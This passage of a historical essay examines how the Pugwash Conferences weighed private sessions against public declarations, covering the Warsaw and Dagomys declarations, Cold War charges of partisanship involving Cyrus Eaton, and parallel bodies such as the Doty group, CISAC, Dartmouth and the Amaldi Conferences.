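Calogero's second objection was that going public achieved very little beyond "a few headlines in a few newspapers". He thought this impact ridiculously small compared with what Pugwash could do through discreet contacts and eminent individuals. In the same paper, however, he admitted that even with Pugwash's help, an individual's influence on world affairs remained marginal and perhaps negligible. Nobody has measured either of these small effects, so they are hard to rank with much confidence. Calogero also judged publicity by newspaper coverage, whereas Epstein was thinking of public education, which might take years to change anyone's vote. Calogero did not oppose public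 education, and praised a book on the dangers of nuclear war that had come out of a Pugwash symposium in 1978.

### What the symposium recommended

The recommendations followed Calogero on the main point and gave Epstein part of what he wanted. Participants agreed to re-emphasise that all Pugwash discussions were private. They called the private channel between opposing sides one of Pugwash's most valuable functions, and recommended that the organisation normally keep a low profile. But they also said that it had a responsibility to inform other scholars and the public, and that it should make its views known as widely as possible "where appropriate", with the Council deciding when that was.

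They also proposed public meetings alongside conferences, symposia and workshops, and wanted Pugwash to publish factual material, textbooks and a refereed selection of papers. The refereed volumes did appear, including Rotblat and Goldanskii's *Global Problems and Common Security* (1989), subtitled *Annals of Pugwash 1988*. They suggested encouraging members of the United Nations to present Pugwash reports as official documents. Finally, the participants asked national groups to assess, and report back before the Warsaw conference, what influence Pugwash meetings had on their governments and scientific communities, something Pugwash evidently still did not know after twenty-four years.

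### Attention, use and influence

A public text gets attention if people notice it, and it has influence if somebody acts differently because of it. People may also use the text to support what they would have done anyway, which is more than attention but less than influence. Epstein's argument depends on influence, because the public has to read or hear about a statement, press its government harder as a result, and succeed.

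Pugwash usually struggled even to get attention. Rotblat admitted that the media took little notice of its conference statements. In May 1979 Pugwash published an editorial by Kaplan, "Are we heard?", in reply to readers who doubted whether its statements for United Nations conferences had any effect. These readers compared the statements to drops from an eye-dropper in a flood of paper. Kaplan's answer was "at least 'sometimes'".

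Kaplan's best example was a set of guidelines for scientific cooperation with poor countries, which Pugwash had published that January. He reported that the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, had included many of the recommendations in its draft programme for a United Nations conference on science and development. This is stronger evidence of influence than any headline, because other people could compare the two texts. But Kaplan was writing before the conference met, and some of the ideas may already have been in circulation. The example also gives little support to Epstein's argument, since the guidelines reached negotiators directly, without public pressure.

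For the same conference, the Executive Committee proposed taxing military spending in all countries and using the proceeds for development, but no such tax exists. The two proposals differed in how much governments would have to give up, which probably mattered more than how many people had read them.

It is easier to show that people used Pugwash's public statements than that the statements influenced them. At Rehovot, the Soviet participant Vassili Emelyanov quoted with approval the Pugwash Council's 1977 declaration against the neutron bomb and cruise missiles, then quoted Brezhnev at length on the Soviet Union's desire for peace. The Soviet government opposed both of these American weapons anyway. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto was used for longer and more widely. Twenty-seven years after Russell read it aloud in London, European scientists and engineers quoted it in a statement against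 the arms race on their continent, printed in Europhysics News (1982). They drew words and famous names from the Manifesto, though they presumably already held the opinion.

### The Warsaw declaration of 1982

The Warsaw conference, from 26 to 31 August 1982, marked the twenty-fifth anniversary of Pugwash. For the occasion, ninety-seven Nobel laureates, all scientists, signed Pugwash's *The Dangers of Nuclear War* (1982). Fifty-one were listed under the United States, twenty under Britain and six under the Soviet Union. Pugwash was returning to the method of the Manifesto, a short appeal signed by famous people, but it could no longer count on such people attending its meetings. Patricia Lindop, a British medical scientist, had shown at Rehovot that Nobel laureates made up 12.5 per cent of conference participants in the first five years but only about 2 per cent in the latest period.

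The signatories adopted Epstein's diagnosis almost word for word. They wrote that disarmament was technically possible and that "all that is lacking is political will." They called on governments to stop developing new nuclear weapons and freeze their arsenals as a first step towards reducing them. They also asked scientists to become directly involved in preventing nuclear war, and all peoples to support measures against the nuclear threat.

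A freeze was a specific policy, and the Reagan administration opposed it. Pugwash therefore came close to having a line, which Calogero had warned against. An American hawk could reasonably have concluded from the declaration that Pugwash had taken a side in a domestic debate.

On 8 September, soon after the declaration appeared, Poland's ambassador in Geneva asked the Committee on Disarmament to circulate it as an official document, much as the people at Rehovot had hoped governments would. This brought the declaration to the negotiators' attention, but it is not evidence that any of them changed position. Poland's government, which had imposed martial law the previous December, had its own reasons to be associated with ninety-seven Nobel laureates.

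The conference also drew press coverage, though not the kind Pugwash wanted. In a letter of 24 September (Pugwash 1982), Kaplan told the American biologist Matthew Meselson that Warsaw had been "a bruising but necessary affair." He complained about a "malicious" article by the columnist Flora Lewis in *The New York Times* and the *International Herald Tribune*. The *Herald Tribune* had printed Pugwash's reply, and Kaplan hoped the *Times* would too, to undo some of the damage. Such coverage could reduce support for Pugwash without advancing disarmament.

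Any later change of policy would be hard to trace to the Warsaw declaration, because so many people were making similar appeals. The American freeze campaign had begun two years earlier, and hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York in June 1982. In its own anniversary declaration, the Canadian Pugwash Group said that scientists had a duty to help inform and educate governments and peoples. On 24 September, presidents of scientific academies and other scientists from around the world presented the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) to the Pope. The superpowers never agreed on a freeze. At most, the laureates added respectability to a demand that was already popular. Rotblat had wanted scientists to give this kind of help, though the laureates supplied their names rather than new facts.

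### The Dagomys Declaration of 1988

The next major declaration came on 3 September 1988, at the end of a conference in Dagomys, on the Soviet coast of the Black Sea. Pugwash (1988) called on all scientists to concern themselves with two dangers besides nuclear war: the destruction of the environment on a global scale and the failure to meet the basic needs of a growing majority of mankind. The Council warned that these could lead to a massive catastrophe even without nuclear war. It wanted less use of fossil fuels, more reforestation, investment in renewable energy and a complete end to the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons, which were damaging the ozone layer.

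The Council normally included such opinions in its general statement on a conference. In the preface to Pugwash's *The Dagomys Declaration* (1988), it explained that it was taking the "unusual step" of issuing a separate text because the links between these dangers were important and timely enough to justify special efforts to communicate them. Calogero, the chief opponent of going public, was by then a member of the Executive Committee, the body that made this exception.

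The change of subject was a victory for a minority view at Rehovot. Most participants there had wanted Pugwash to take up development mainly when it was connected with possible wars. Samuel Okoye, a Nigerian scientist, had objected that nuclear war was mostly a worry of the rich, and quoted an Igbo proverb that "he who is already on the ground need fear no fall." In 1988 he was on the Council that issued the declaration. Pugwash's private debates thus helped shape its public statements, though the outside world had changed as well.

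Specialists paid some attention to Dagomys. Myers (1989) reported on the conference for readers of the journal *Environmental Conservation* in *Thirty-eighth Pugwash Conference on Science and World Affairs*, and a student Pugwash chapter at the University of Michigan still had the declaration on its website in 2001. These readers were probably already concerned about the environment.

In 1990 governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, and agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, as the Pugwash Council had asked. This is weaker evidence of the Council's influence than it first appears, because DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in March 1988, six months before the Dagomys conference, that it would stop making the chemicals. Atmospheric scientists had persuaded industry and governments with new measurements of ozone loss, and the Council had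 no measurements to add.

### The Nobel Peace Prize of 1995

The Nobel Peace Prize brought Pugwash public recognition that it could not have arranged for itself. The encyclopedia article *Pugwash Conferences* quotes the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which honoured Rotblat and Pugwash "for their efforts" to make nuclear weapons less important in world affairs and eventually to abolish them. The committee did not say in that sentence whether the efforts had worked, or whether closed sessions or public statements had contributed more. The prize came in 1995, fifty years after the bombing of Hiroshima and forty years after the Manifesto.

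Pugwash attributes most of its influence to private contacts. Its own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, says that its findings reach policymakers "most directly" through people who attend the meetings or know the participants, and describes newsletters, papers and policy briefs as additional means. If Pugwash had good evidence that its public texts were influential, it would probably have mentioned it there, although it had no better proof for many of its claims about private influence.

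The Nobel Committee also hoped that the prize would encourage world leaders to "intensify their efforts to rid the world of nuclear weapons." That was much closer to Epstein's approach than to Calogero's, and the committee provided the publicity.

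## How statements and closed doors drew charges of partisanship

The Nobel Committee praised Pugwash four years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, but during the Cold War many people in the West thought less of it. According to Kraft and Sachse, critics called the Western participants naive, or communist "stooges", and suspected that Pugwash was a front, an organisation that looks independent but serves a party or government. Its leaders stressed their political neutrality, but this did little to satisfy these critics.

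Some of the suspicion of Pugwash was plain hostility to anyone who talked to communists. But there were also better reasons for it, and several came from the way Pugwash divided its work between closed sessions and public statements.

### The Senate analysis of 1961

In 1961 the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which looked for communist influence in American life, published an analysis arguing that the Pugwash conferences served Soviet propaganda. Senator Thomas Dodd, who led much of the subcommittee's work, already opposed Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who had paid for the first conferences.

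The charge of partisanship can be serious even if no one at Pugwash took orders from Moscow, because scientists from both blocs can honestly agree on a text whose wording helps one bloc more than the other. Kraft and Sachse note that Pugwash's leaders were careful even with the word "peace", because many people in the West regarded it as a Soviet slogan. In the 1981 Pugwash newsletter, Klaus Gottstein discussed the term "non-use of force". He explained that Soviet doctrine always justified using force to support friendly liberation movements and governments. A Soviet and an American scientist could therefore both endorse a sentence against the use of force, although only the American would think it ruled out force in support of his own side's allies. Gottstein wanted participants to learn each other's vocabulary, but newspaper readers would not have had that help.

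The reception of the Vienna Declaration gave critics further grounds for charging Pugwash with partisanship. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) reports that the Soviet and Chinese press covered the 1958 conference and its declaration in great detail, while the response in the West was much weaker. Both governments controlled what their newspapers printed, so the coverage showed that Moscow and Beijing found the text useful.

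The Soviet government also seems to have liked public statements in general. When the Continuing Committee sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists in 1959, 83 per cent of the Soviet recipients replied, but only 20 per cent of those in Western countries. An overwhelming majority of the Soviet scientists wanted large open meetings that would influence public opinion, while most of the Western scientists who answered preferred smaller conferences or study groups on specific problems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences organised the survey in its own country and, Sachse thinks, probably evaluated the replies as well, so the result may reflect official policy as much as the scientists' own views. That strengthens the critics' case, because it suggests that public declarations were the part of Pugwash's work that suited the Soviet government best.

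A government can make use of a statement without having shaped it, so Soviet approval of the declarations doesn't show that they were Soviet texts. At Vienna the participants had also asked for controls on disarmament and for science free of imposed dogma, which were not typical Soviet demands. Knowing who welcomed a claim about fallout also does little to establish whether it is true. But the Senate staff were asking whom the conferences helped, and the reception of the declarations is relevant to that question.

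The Continuing Committee drafted a statement about a "Dodd report". Sachse dates the undated draft to around September 1960, so the committee was either answering an earlier attack by Dodd or writing somewhat later than she estimates. She cites the draft as one of her sources for the phrase "private but not secret". If that was the main point of the reply, the committee answered a complaint about access to the meetings but did not address the harder complaint that their results favoured one side.

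Pugwash's leaders did more to address the second complaint when they chose participants. The British and American leaders tried to invite Western scientists from both the left and the right, including some with ties to their governments. The physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped organise the first conference, stepped back because he feared his left-wing commitments would harm its reputation. The precaution was sensible, but nobody could balance the Soviet delegation in the same way.

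### Cyrus Eaton and the Pugwash name

The committee could decide what went into its own statements, but it had much less control over Eaton, who talked to the press constantly and called the participants his scientists.

Eaton had offered to pay for a conference within days of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, on condition that it met at his lodge. Russell and his colleagues refused. They hoped to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain, so they went back to him. They insisted that he keep the scientists' conference strictly separate from his other activities. But he kept holding his own retreats at the lodge until 1961, also under the name Pugwash, and neither he nor most journalists bothered to distinguish them from the scientists' meetings.

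Eaton himself believed that capitalism and communism could coexist, and that the Soviet leaders wanted peace and would gradually come to like the American way of life. In a television interview in May 1958, he compared the surveillance of American citizens to the Gestapo's. The chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities announced a subpoena, but it never came. Most of the North American press took Eaton's side on free speech, but he had much less support on foreign policy.

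The Continuing Committee had decided not to publish any documents from the Lac Beauport conference of 1958. In June, a few days after receiving a friendly letter from Khrushchev, Eaton issued a public statement that discussed the conference anyway and presented the letter as proof that Russia wanted to meet America half-way. That September he was Khrushchev's guest in Moscow and travelled straight from there to the Kitzbühel conference. Americans paid more attention to his Moscow visit than to the conference.

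By 1960 the association with Eaton had become embarrassing. In May the Paris summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and Khrushchev publicly insulted President Eisenhower. The next day Khrushchev waited on the red carpet at a Paris airport to greet the Eatons, then chatted with them for twenty minutes in front of the cameras. In July Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize at Pugwash before about 5,000 people. In his speech he mentioned more than twenty conferences under the Pugwash name, but only five had been the scientists' own. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a Soviet member of the Continuing Committee, also spoke at the ceremony, so the committee's Western members could not claim that Eaton alone had confused the scientists' conferences with the others.

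The private sessions made the problem worse. Reporters who wanted to know about a conference could read a careful statement from which the participants had removed all controversy, or they could telephone Eaton, who was rich, funny and rude about the secretary of state. Sachse points out that Eaton supplied the better stories. The scientists would have had a better chance of competing with him if they had been willing to describe their arguments to the press.

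The committee discussed Eaton for much of a three-day meeting in June 1960. Russell had remarked that Eaton was interested only in Cyrus Eaton, but the members feared making an enemy of a man with so much influence in the press, and Cecil Powell advised against any formal break. Over the summer the American presidential campaign grew more bitter, and several Americans withdrew from the conference planned for Moscow in September. Rotblat had to postpone it until after the election.

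On 10 September Jerome Wiesner explained the Americans' "politically embarrassing situation" to a hastily called committee meeting in London. He wanted the Moscow conference to get as little publicity as possible without seeming completely secret. Three days later the news agency United Press International reported Eaton as saying that the next session of his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow because the State Department refused to let physicists from communist China attend. Two months before a presidential election, Eaton had claimed the conference as his own and blamed the American government for its location.

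The three American members of the committee, Eugene Rabinowitch, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown, replied with a public letter in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Rabinowitch edited the magazine, so in effect he was writing to himself. They made four main points:

- Eaton had paid for three conferences in Canada and much of the one in Austria, but he had not initiated them or had any say in their content.
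- In future he could not finance any conference and could attend only as a guest.
- Soviet scientists had offered to host the next conference because all the earlier ones had met in the West.
- Nobody had yet explored the possibility of an American venue, but the three men wanted to hold a conference in the United States as soon as possible.

The letter corrected Eaton's account, but it also confirmed that Eaton, an admirer of Khrushchev, had paid most of the early bills. It came from the American members alone, though Sachse thinks they could count on the tacit consent of their Soviet colleagues, who had agreed in London to restrain Eaton at the Moscow conference. A Soviet reader could still have seen partisanship here too, because one national group was explaining Pugwash to its own public in terms chosen for an American election.

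At the urging of its American and British members, the committee also removed Eaton's assistant, Betty Royon, who had run the conference office. It gave her secretarial role to Vladimir Pavlichenko, the KGB's man at the conferences. It ruled that nobody could issue publicity about the Moscow conference without consulting the committee. Soviet press censorship helped keep Eaton quiet in Moscow, which gave the Americans some protection from the charge of communist sympathies.

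The name was harder to deal with. A new public relations officer, the British peer and journalist Wayland Young, spent three years correcting newspaper reports and tried to replace "Pugwash" with "Conferences on Science and World Affairs". In 1962 the London conference combined the two names and let each national group shorten the result as it liked, but in everyday use people kept saying "Pugwash".

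### What a consensus text left out

Removing a talkative patron did not solve a more basic problem, which Francesco Calogero described in the 1981 newsletter. He wrote that in some political systems an eminent person can publicly criticise his own government, even abroad, and still influence its policy, while in others this is "quite impossible". Since Pugwash worked by consensus, it constantly risked appearing biased, "by omission if not by commission". He feared this would damage its prestige and eventually destroy the mutual trust on which it depended.

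The need for consensus can make a statement look partisan. Suppose a conference considers two sentences, one criticising an American missile and the other a Soviet one. An American physicist who dislikes both missiles can accept both sentences. His Soviet colleague may privately agree with him, but can safely accept only the first. The conference therefore publishes only the first. Every participant believes the published text, but it criticises only the United States.

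The passages that Vassili Emelyanov quoted at Rehovot from the Pugwash Council's 1977 declaration are a possible example. They criticised two American weapons and mentioned "other new types of weapons", but did not name the SS-20, the new Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe. Emelyanov chose the quotations, so they are not a fair sample of the declaration, but they show that a Soviet official could use it to support his government's case despite the general phrase.

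Careful drafting can avoid charges of partisanship. Participants can blame nobody, as they did in Vienna, or make the same demand of both sides. But a statement that blames nobody may treat an aggressor and its victim alike, and the same demand may burden one side much more than the other.

The debate about missiles in Europe shows how difficult equal treatment was and gives critics one of their best arguments. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles from 1983. Calogero recalled that four days later the Pugwash Executive Committee responded by deciding to hold a workshop on the subject. The Soviet Union had already been deploying SS-20s for some time, so a critic could fairly ask why the Western plan had prompted a series of emergency workshops when the Soviet missiles had not.

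Calogero also described how Soviet participants had rejected a moratorium on deployments before NATO's decision. They had considered it unbalanced because it would have stopped a Soviet programme that was under way, while NATO had nothing comparable to stop. In February 1981 Brezhnev proposed a moratorium himself. By then the Soviet Union had perhaps a hundred more SS-20s and was adding about one a week. In May the Executive Committee urged both superpowers to halt deployments. Its wording was even-handed, but in practice the appeal resembled Brezhnev's offer and would have let the Soviet Union keep what it had gained since refusing the same idea.

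Calogero conceded that a moratorium would vindicate the people in Moscow who had opposed the idea two years earlier. He supported it anyway because he expected the alternative to be hundreds of new missiles on both sides, and because Western Europe had lived with Soviet superiority in these weapons for about twenty years. This is a reasonable defence of the policy but a less convincing defence of Pugwash's neutrality, because a Western government that disagreed with him about the military balance would still have seen Pugwash supporting a Soviet proposal.

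His account also suggests that outsiders had an incomplete picture, since Western participants had apparently discussed a moratorium privately with their Soviet colleagues when it would have required a sacrifice from Moscow. Because Pugwash's criticism of the West appeared in its public statements while much of its criticism of the Soviet Union stayed in closed sessions, the organization could look more one-sided than it was.

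Patricia Lindop wanted participants whose careers had made them "relatively invulnerable to political pressures". More such people would have made the debates franker, but they would hardly have solved Calogero's problem, since the most eminent Soviet scientists also had the most to lose by publicly opposing the party.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

Participants could often leave a disputed weapon out of a statement without anyone noticing, but the Vietnam War was too widely reported for that. The United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965, and Pugwash met in Venice the following month. The war divided participants there and at the next three conferences, in Addis Ababa, in Sopot, Poland, and in Ronneby, Sweden, in September 1967.

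A Soviet or Polish participant could condemn the bombing without risk, since his government did so every day. The choice was harder for an American, even one who hated the war. If he joined in, officials in Washington could say that Pugwash had finally revealed its political sympathies, and he might lose the access that made him useful. Bernard Feld had already felt in Venice that Washington was testing the American participants. But silence was also a political choice, and scientists who had warned the world about deaths from fallout would have struggled to explain why they said nothing about deaths from bombing.

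Because Pugwash was private and unofficial, the two sides could keep talking about the war, and a small group later arranged the contact with Hanoi. But at the end of every conference, somebody still had to decide whether to mention the war in public. The people who most wanted Pugwash to condemn the war could not know about the effort to end it, because that effort depended on secrecy.

Fifteen years later, participants again discussed a superpower's war at length in private, but this time the Soviet participants were the ones who could not have joined in a condemnation. The first workshop on missiles in Europe met in January 1980, just after the Soviet Union had sent its army into Afghanistan, and participants spent most of their time on the invasion. Soviet troops were still there in May 1981, but the Executive Committee did not mention them in its statement on the fourth workshop in the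 series, which dealt with nuclear weapons.

Etienne Bauer, a French participant at Rehovot, was impatient with this kind of tact. In what he called "disrespectful thoughts", he asked whether the Brezhnev doctrine, under which a socialist country had to remain socialist, was a form of imperialism, and whether it was normal for Cuban troops to carry out Soviet policy in Africa. He complained that Pugwash kept discussing the same subjects and had disbanded its working group on current conflicts. But he thought small, secret meetings were more effective than ever, and he did not want more public statements. He suggested an emergency procedure for crises such as those in Poland, Ethiopia, Afghanistan and El Salvador.

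Bauer's approach makes sense for someone who wants to stop a war, but there is a serious objection to it. A government that has invaded another country may be glad to discuss the invasion in private, where it can appear reasonable without political consequences. Anyone who thinks public shame is one of the few things such a government fears will see public silence as a favour to it. The objection applies equally to the United States in 1966 and the Soviet Union in 1980.

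### Suspicion of the closed doors

The closed sessions would have aroused suspicion even if Pugwash had never issued a statement. When journalists pestered participants for interviews at the Baden conference in 1959, the leaders answered that the meetings were "private but not secret." They meant that the doors were closed but that all Pugwashites, and heads of state, could read the proceedings. Since the press could not, an American taxpayer might have objected that Khrushchev was allowed to know what the scientists had said while the American public was not.

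In the summer of 1960 Rotblat told his colleagues on the committee that they could not ignore the complaint that people outside a small circle knew very little about Pugwash. More than twenty years into Pugwash's history, Bauer praised secret meetings, which suggests that the distinction between privacy and secrecy had not fully convinced even the participants.

Closed sessions also made false accusations hard to refute. In May 1958 Eaton told Rotblat that the House committee, the FBI and the CIA were monitoring participants and passing false information to politicians and the press, including a claim that Hans Thirring was a Soviet agent. Eaton was not an impartial witness, but if anyone did accuse Thirring of following a Soviet line in the sessions, his colleagues could not publish what he had said there without breaking their own rules.

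The critics were right about more than they could have known. Some Soviet participants arrived with written instructions, and the KGB had a man in the room, to whom the committee gave secretarial work. A Western newspaper that discovered this in 1960 would have had a very damaging story. Outsiders could see none of it, which is what people fear about closed meetings. Organisers of a private forum who ask for the public's trust are asking people to assume that nothing like this is hidden.

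Control of the Soviet delegation did not amount to control of Pugwash, and the best evidence is the committee's dispute about publicity. The Soviet members had seen little need to separate private meetings from public conferences, and Aleksandr Topchiev believed that eminent scientists could influence governments and public opinion at the same time. In September 1960 he nevertheless accepted the Americans' terms, and the conferences continued as private meetings until further notice. The Soviet members had given way on a question that mattered to both sides, but they did so in a closed committee meeting, so Pugwash could not cite the concession publicly as evidence of its independence.

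Officials, unlike the public, could check for themselves. The British government at first regarded the conferences as "communist front gatherings" and was still unsure about them in 1959. It then asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to put together a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for the Moscow conference. The Foreign Office was so impressed by the possibilities that it backed the two conferences held in Britain in 1962. It also tried to influence who attended and what they said. This was a new reason to doubt Pugwash's independence, because British participants might now be speaking for their government, as Soviet participants did for theirs.

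### Which charges depended on the format

If Pugwash had issued no public statements, nobody could have accused it of endorsing one side's text or leaving out the other side's missiles. Open sessions would have answered the charge of secrecy, and would probably have shown that Western participants criticised Soviet policy more often than the statements suggested. But they would also have made it more dangerous for Soviet scientists to agree with that criticism.

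Eaton caused trouble because Pugwash had a public name but met in private. Topchiev argued that an efficient public relations officer could quickly correct the impressions Eaton created. Young's experience suggests this was too optimistic, but he started only in 1960, when newspapers had been linking Eaton with the scientists for years. The committee might have limited the damage by appointing, in 1957, a spokesman with something interesting to say.

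The most damaging suspicion would probably have arisen in any format. The Americans who withdrew in the summer of 1960 feared that political opponents would attack them for going to Moscow during an election campaign. They were not worried about a declaration or about what outsiders might imagine was happening behind closed doors. Sachse describes American anti-communists who saw the Soviet Union behind every peace and disarmament initiative. They would have found an open conference just as suspicious, and would have had more statements to quote as evidence.

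How much such charges mattered depended on Pugwash's aims, as Rabinowitch explained to Rotblat in a letter of May 1959. They could ignore suspicions about their respectability if they wanted to mobilise the world's scientists and influence public opinion, but they needed the trust of the "establishments" if they wanted to provide an indirect channel between governments. Rabinowitch preferred the channel, and for the private meetings he wanted people such as NATO's scientific adviser and a strategist from the RAND Corporation, a military research institute. He thought these meetings could do very well without the "Powells, Paulings, or even Harrison Browns".

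To avoid looking partisan, the Continuing Committee kept quiet even when American politicians put pressure on one of its own participants. In 1960 Linus Pauling was in trouble with Dodd's subcommittee for refusing to name the people who had helped him campaign against nuclear tests. In June Topchiev asked the committee to send Pauling a message of solidarity, but it did not, and in September it still considered such a message inappropriate. Wiesner said that Pauling had better stay away from Moscow because his presence would bring unfavourable publicity.

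## Organisations that kept private talks and public advocacy apart

Pauling's campaign was awkward for the Continuing Committee because Pugwash held private talks and issued public statements under one name. Other groups did only one of these, or gave the two jobs to different bodies. In 1957 Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, a public campaign against nuclear tests. He set up a separate conference for private talks between Americans and Russians.

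Rotblat thought Pugwash had outlasted its rivals because it was informal. He wrote in the 1981 Pugwash newsletter that groups with similar aims but formal constitutions had "foundered, or are in a state of decay", and that groups close to governments broke down in crises. The only group he named was the Soviet–American study group.

### The study group

In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) writes that the Soviet–American Disarmament Study group was first suggested at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. He argues that scientists needed smaller and more effective meetings than Pugwash's for their expertise to influence politics. Doty soon took over the American side, and people often called it the Doty group.

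The Americans belonged to a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society. The Ford Foundation began funding their work in 1963. The Soviet Academy of Sciences provided the Soviet participants through its vice-president, Mikhail Millionshchikov. According to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy's guide to the committee's files, the first joint meeting took place off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964.

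The files also include a draft press release from 1964 and a "stand-by statement" dated three weeks before a meeting in India in 1966. The organisers presumably wanted something to say if reporters found out. Otherwise the committee mostly reported to the Academy's council and the Ford Foundation.

The group was much closer to governments than a typical Pugwash conference. Seven Americans and ten Soviet participants took part in its December 1967 meeting in Moscow, and the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists their posts. The Americans included Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, and Kissinger, then a White House consultant. The Soviet participants included a lieutenant general who was deputy chief of the commission that ran the Soviet arms industry. Nine more people sat at the back and did not speak, among them a first deputy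 defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel.

According to the confidential minutes, now available as the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, Doty told his hosts, with generals in the audience, that his group had good contacts in government and that its views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's. But he said its members had come as individuals and would point out where their own opinions differed from official policy. He was applying the Pugwash rule that participants attend in an individual capacity.

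The Americans had proposed an agenda that did not mention Vietnam. The Soviet side added Vietnam, which takes up about a third of the minutes. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called the war a great gulf between the two sides. Kissinger, whose secret contact with Hanoi had ended two months earlier, said the United States could stop the bombing if talks followed and North Vietnam did not send more troops south. He said the country would have to accept a communist victory in a free political process, but would not leave if it looked like a military defeat.

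Much of the argument was about whether Hanoi had said that talks *would* or only *could* follow a halt to the bombing. Georgi Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, said Hanoi had repeatedly promised talks if the bombing stopped. Kissinger objected that Hanoi had said only that talks *could* follow, which Washington feared was a trick. Arbatov replied that the two expressions meant the same thing in Russian. The group had at least identified the wording that mattered, because on the same day, 29 December, North Vietnam's foreign minister said in Hanoi that talks *would* follow.

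Neither side could have said most of this in public. But Doty promised to pass the Soviet views on to Washington, and any American who spoke at the meeting knew exactly which parts of the Soviet state were listening. Some of the meeting consisted of set speeches, but the lack of privacy from governments did not rule out frank discussion. Kissinger's explanations were detailed enough for Millionshchikov to ask for the same kind of analysis of wider Soviet–American relations.

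### CISAC

In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, created a Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). Doty's committee had the same initials but belonged to a different academy. In its early years, the National Academy's CISAC mainly held private meetings with a similar group from the Soviet Academy. *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* (Gottstein, 2011) lists eight of these meetings between June 1981 and April 1986, alternating between Moscow and Washington and each lasting two or three days. In June 1985, for example, the participants discussed the stability of strategic forces, the limits set by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, weapons in space and biological weapons.

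CISAC's chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, summed up its ground rule as "No agreements, no joint declarations, no publicity." The committee kept American officials fully informed of its plans and of what happened at the meetings. Doty's behaviour suggests that participants were still allowed some contact with the press. Just back from an informal meeting in Moscow, probably CISAC's, he reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control, Professor Says Upon Return From Moscow* (1982) that Soviet science officials thought the prospects for new agreements "very bleak".

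CISAC also worked in public. Its terms of reference allowed it to publish studies and recommendations, and to answer requests from Congress and the administration. But the Americans made these recommendations in their own name, and the joint meetings produced no text. Because the Americans did not need Soviet consent for what they published, they avoided the bias by omission that Calogero had feared at Pugwash.

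A disadvantage of this arrangement was that CISAC could never offer governments a joint proposal like the black boxes of 1962, and outsiders could not tell whether the two groups agreed about anything. In early 1983, for example, the physicists Richard Garwin and Evgeny Velikhov discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons at a CISAC meeting. That August, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put such weapons into space. Velikhov was well placed to pass the idea on, but the order of events is weak evidence that the meeting influenced Andropov.

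### The Dartmouth Conference

Cousins proposed his conference to the Soviet Peace Committee, an official body, in June 1959 and discussed it with Eisenhower later that year. Participants first met at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in October 1960. The Ford Foundation supported the American side, and the Soviet Peace Committee organised the Soviet side.

Cousins looked beyond experts. The first American delegation included the choreographer Agnes de Mille, a senator and the economist Walt Rostow, who was advising Kennedy. A playwright led the Soviet delegation, which also included a composer, a chemist and a historian. The two delegations discussed nearly everything in Soviet–American relations, off the record. Later conferences took up trade, wars in poorer countries and the environment, so participants who could make no more progress on missiles could move to another subject.

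At first the organisers did not explicitly try to influence policy. By the fifth conference, in 1969, they did, and participants met officials during the conferences and reported to them afterwards. In 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, suggested points for the Americans to stress. In the 1980s, small task forces took over much of the detailed work. They met more often and their membership changed less. Doty and Arbatov led the one on arms control, which met fifteen times between 1983 and 1992. Arbatov was in the Soviet delegation at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, and afterwards he gave the task force copies of his government's proposals.

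That was an unusual degree of trust for an unofficial group. It also shows how far Dartmouth had moved from Cousins's idea of a conversation between citizens. The main conference stopped after 1990, but its task force on regional conflicts continued, and members worked on the civil war in Tajikistan.

### The Amaldi Conferences

In February 1986 CISAC invited about a dozen European scientists to Washington and later asked whether Europe could form a similar committee. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi took up the idea through Italy's national academy, the Accademia dei Lincei. National academies would discuss arms control with each other at conferences that were more institutional than Pugwash but still unofficial.

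Most academies were reluctant. The Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research, replied that it had no mandate to advise the government, and its counterparts in London and Paris were similarly evasive. They allowed their members to attend the June 1988 meeting in Rome only as individuals. Forty-six scientists came, nineteen of them Italian. Amaldi told them they did not represent their academies and adopted the Pugwash rules for closed sessions.

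For the second conference, in 1989, Amaldi went further than Pugwash in separating private talks from public advocacy. The organisers would make public only the fact that the conference had taken place, its agenda and the names of the participants, and they would not press for joint conclusions or minutes. Amaldi expected participants to report to their academies or to higher authorities, but he did not want the conference to negotiate a consensus or influence the political process.

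In a report he wrote that summer, Gottstein argued that this removed a contradiction in Pugwash's work. Pugwash wanted to advise governments, but also to inform the public and sometimes encourage protests against what governments were doing. The academies could concentrate on scientific problems without having to address the public.

This proved hard to practise. A year later, participants said that academies should popularise science and might sometimes criticise their governments. In *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, Gottstein and Matz (2007) told a later Amaldi conference that scientists should generally explain the options and their risks instead of saying what ought to be done. But they also thought scientific institutions had a duty to speak up when the authorities overlooked a danger, and suggested that advice might fail because too few people had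 heard of it. Their paper appeared in publicly available conference proceedings, so the early ban on publicity had evidently not lasted.

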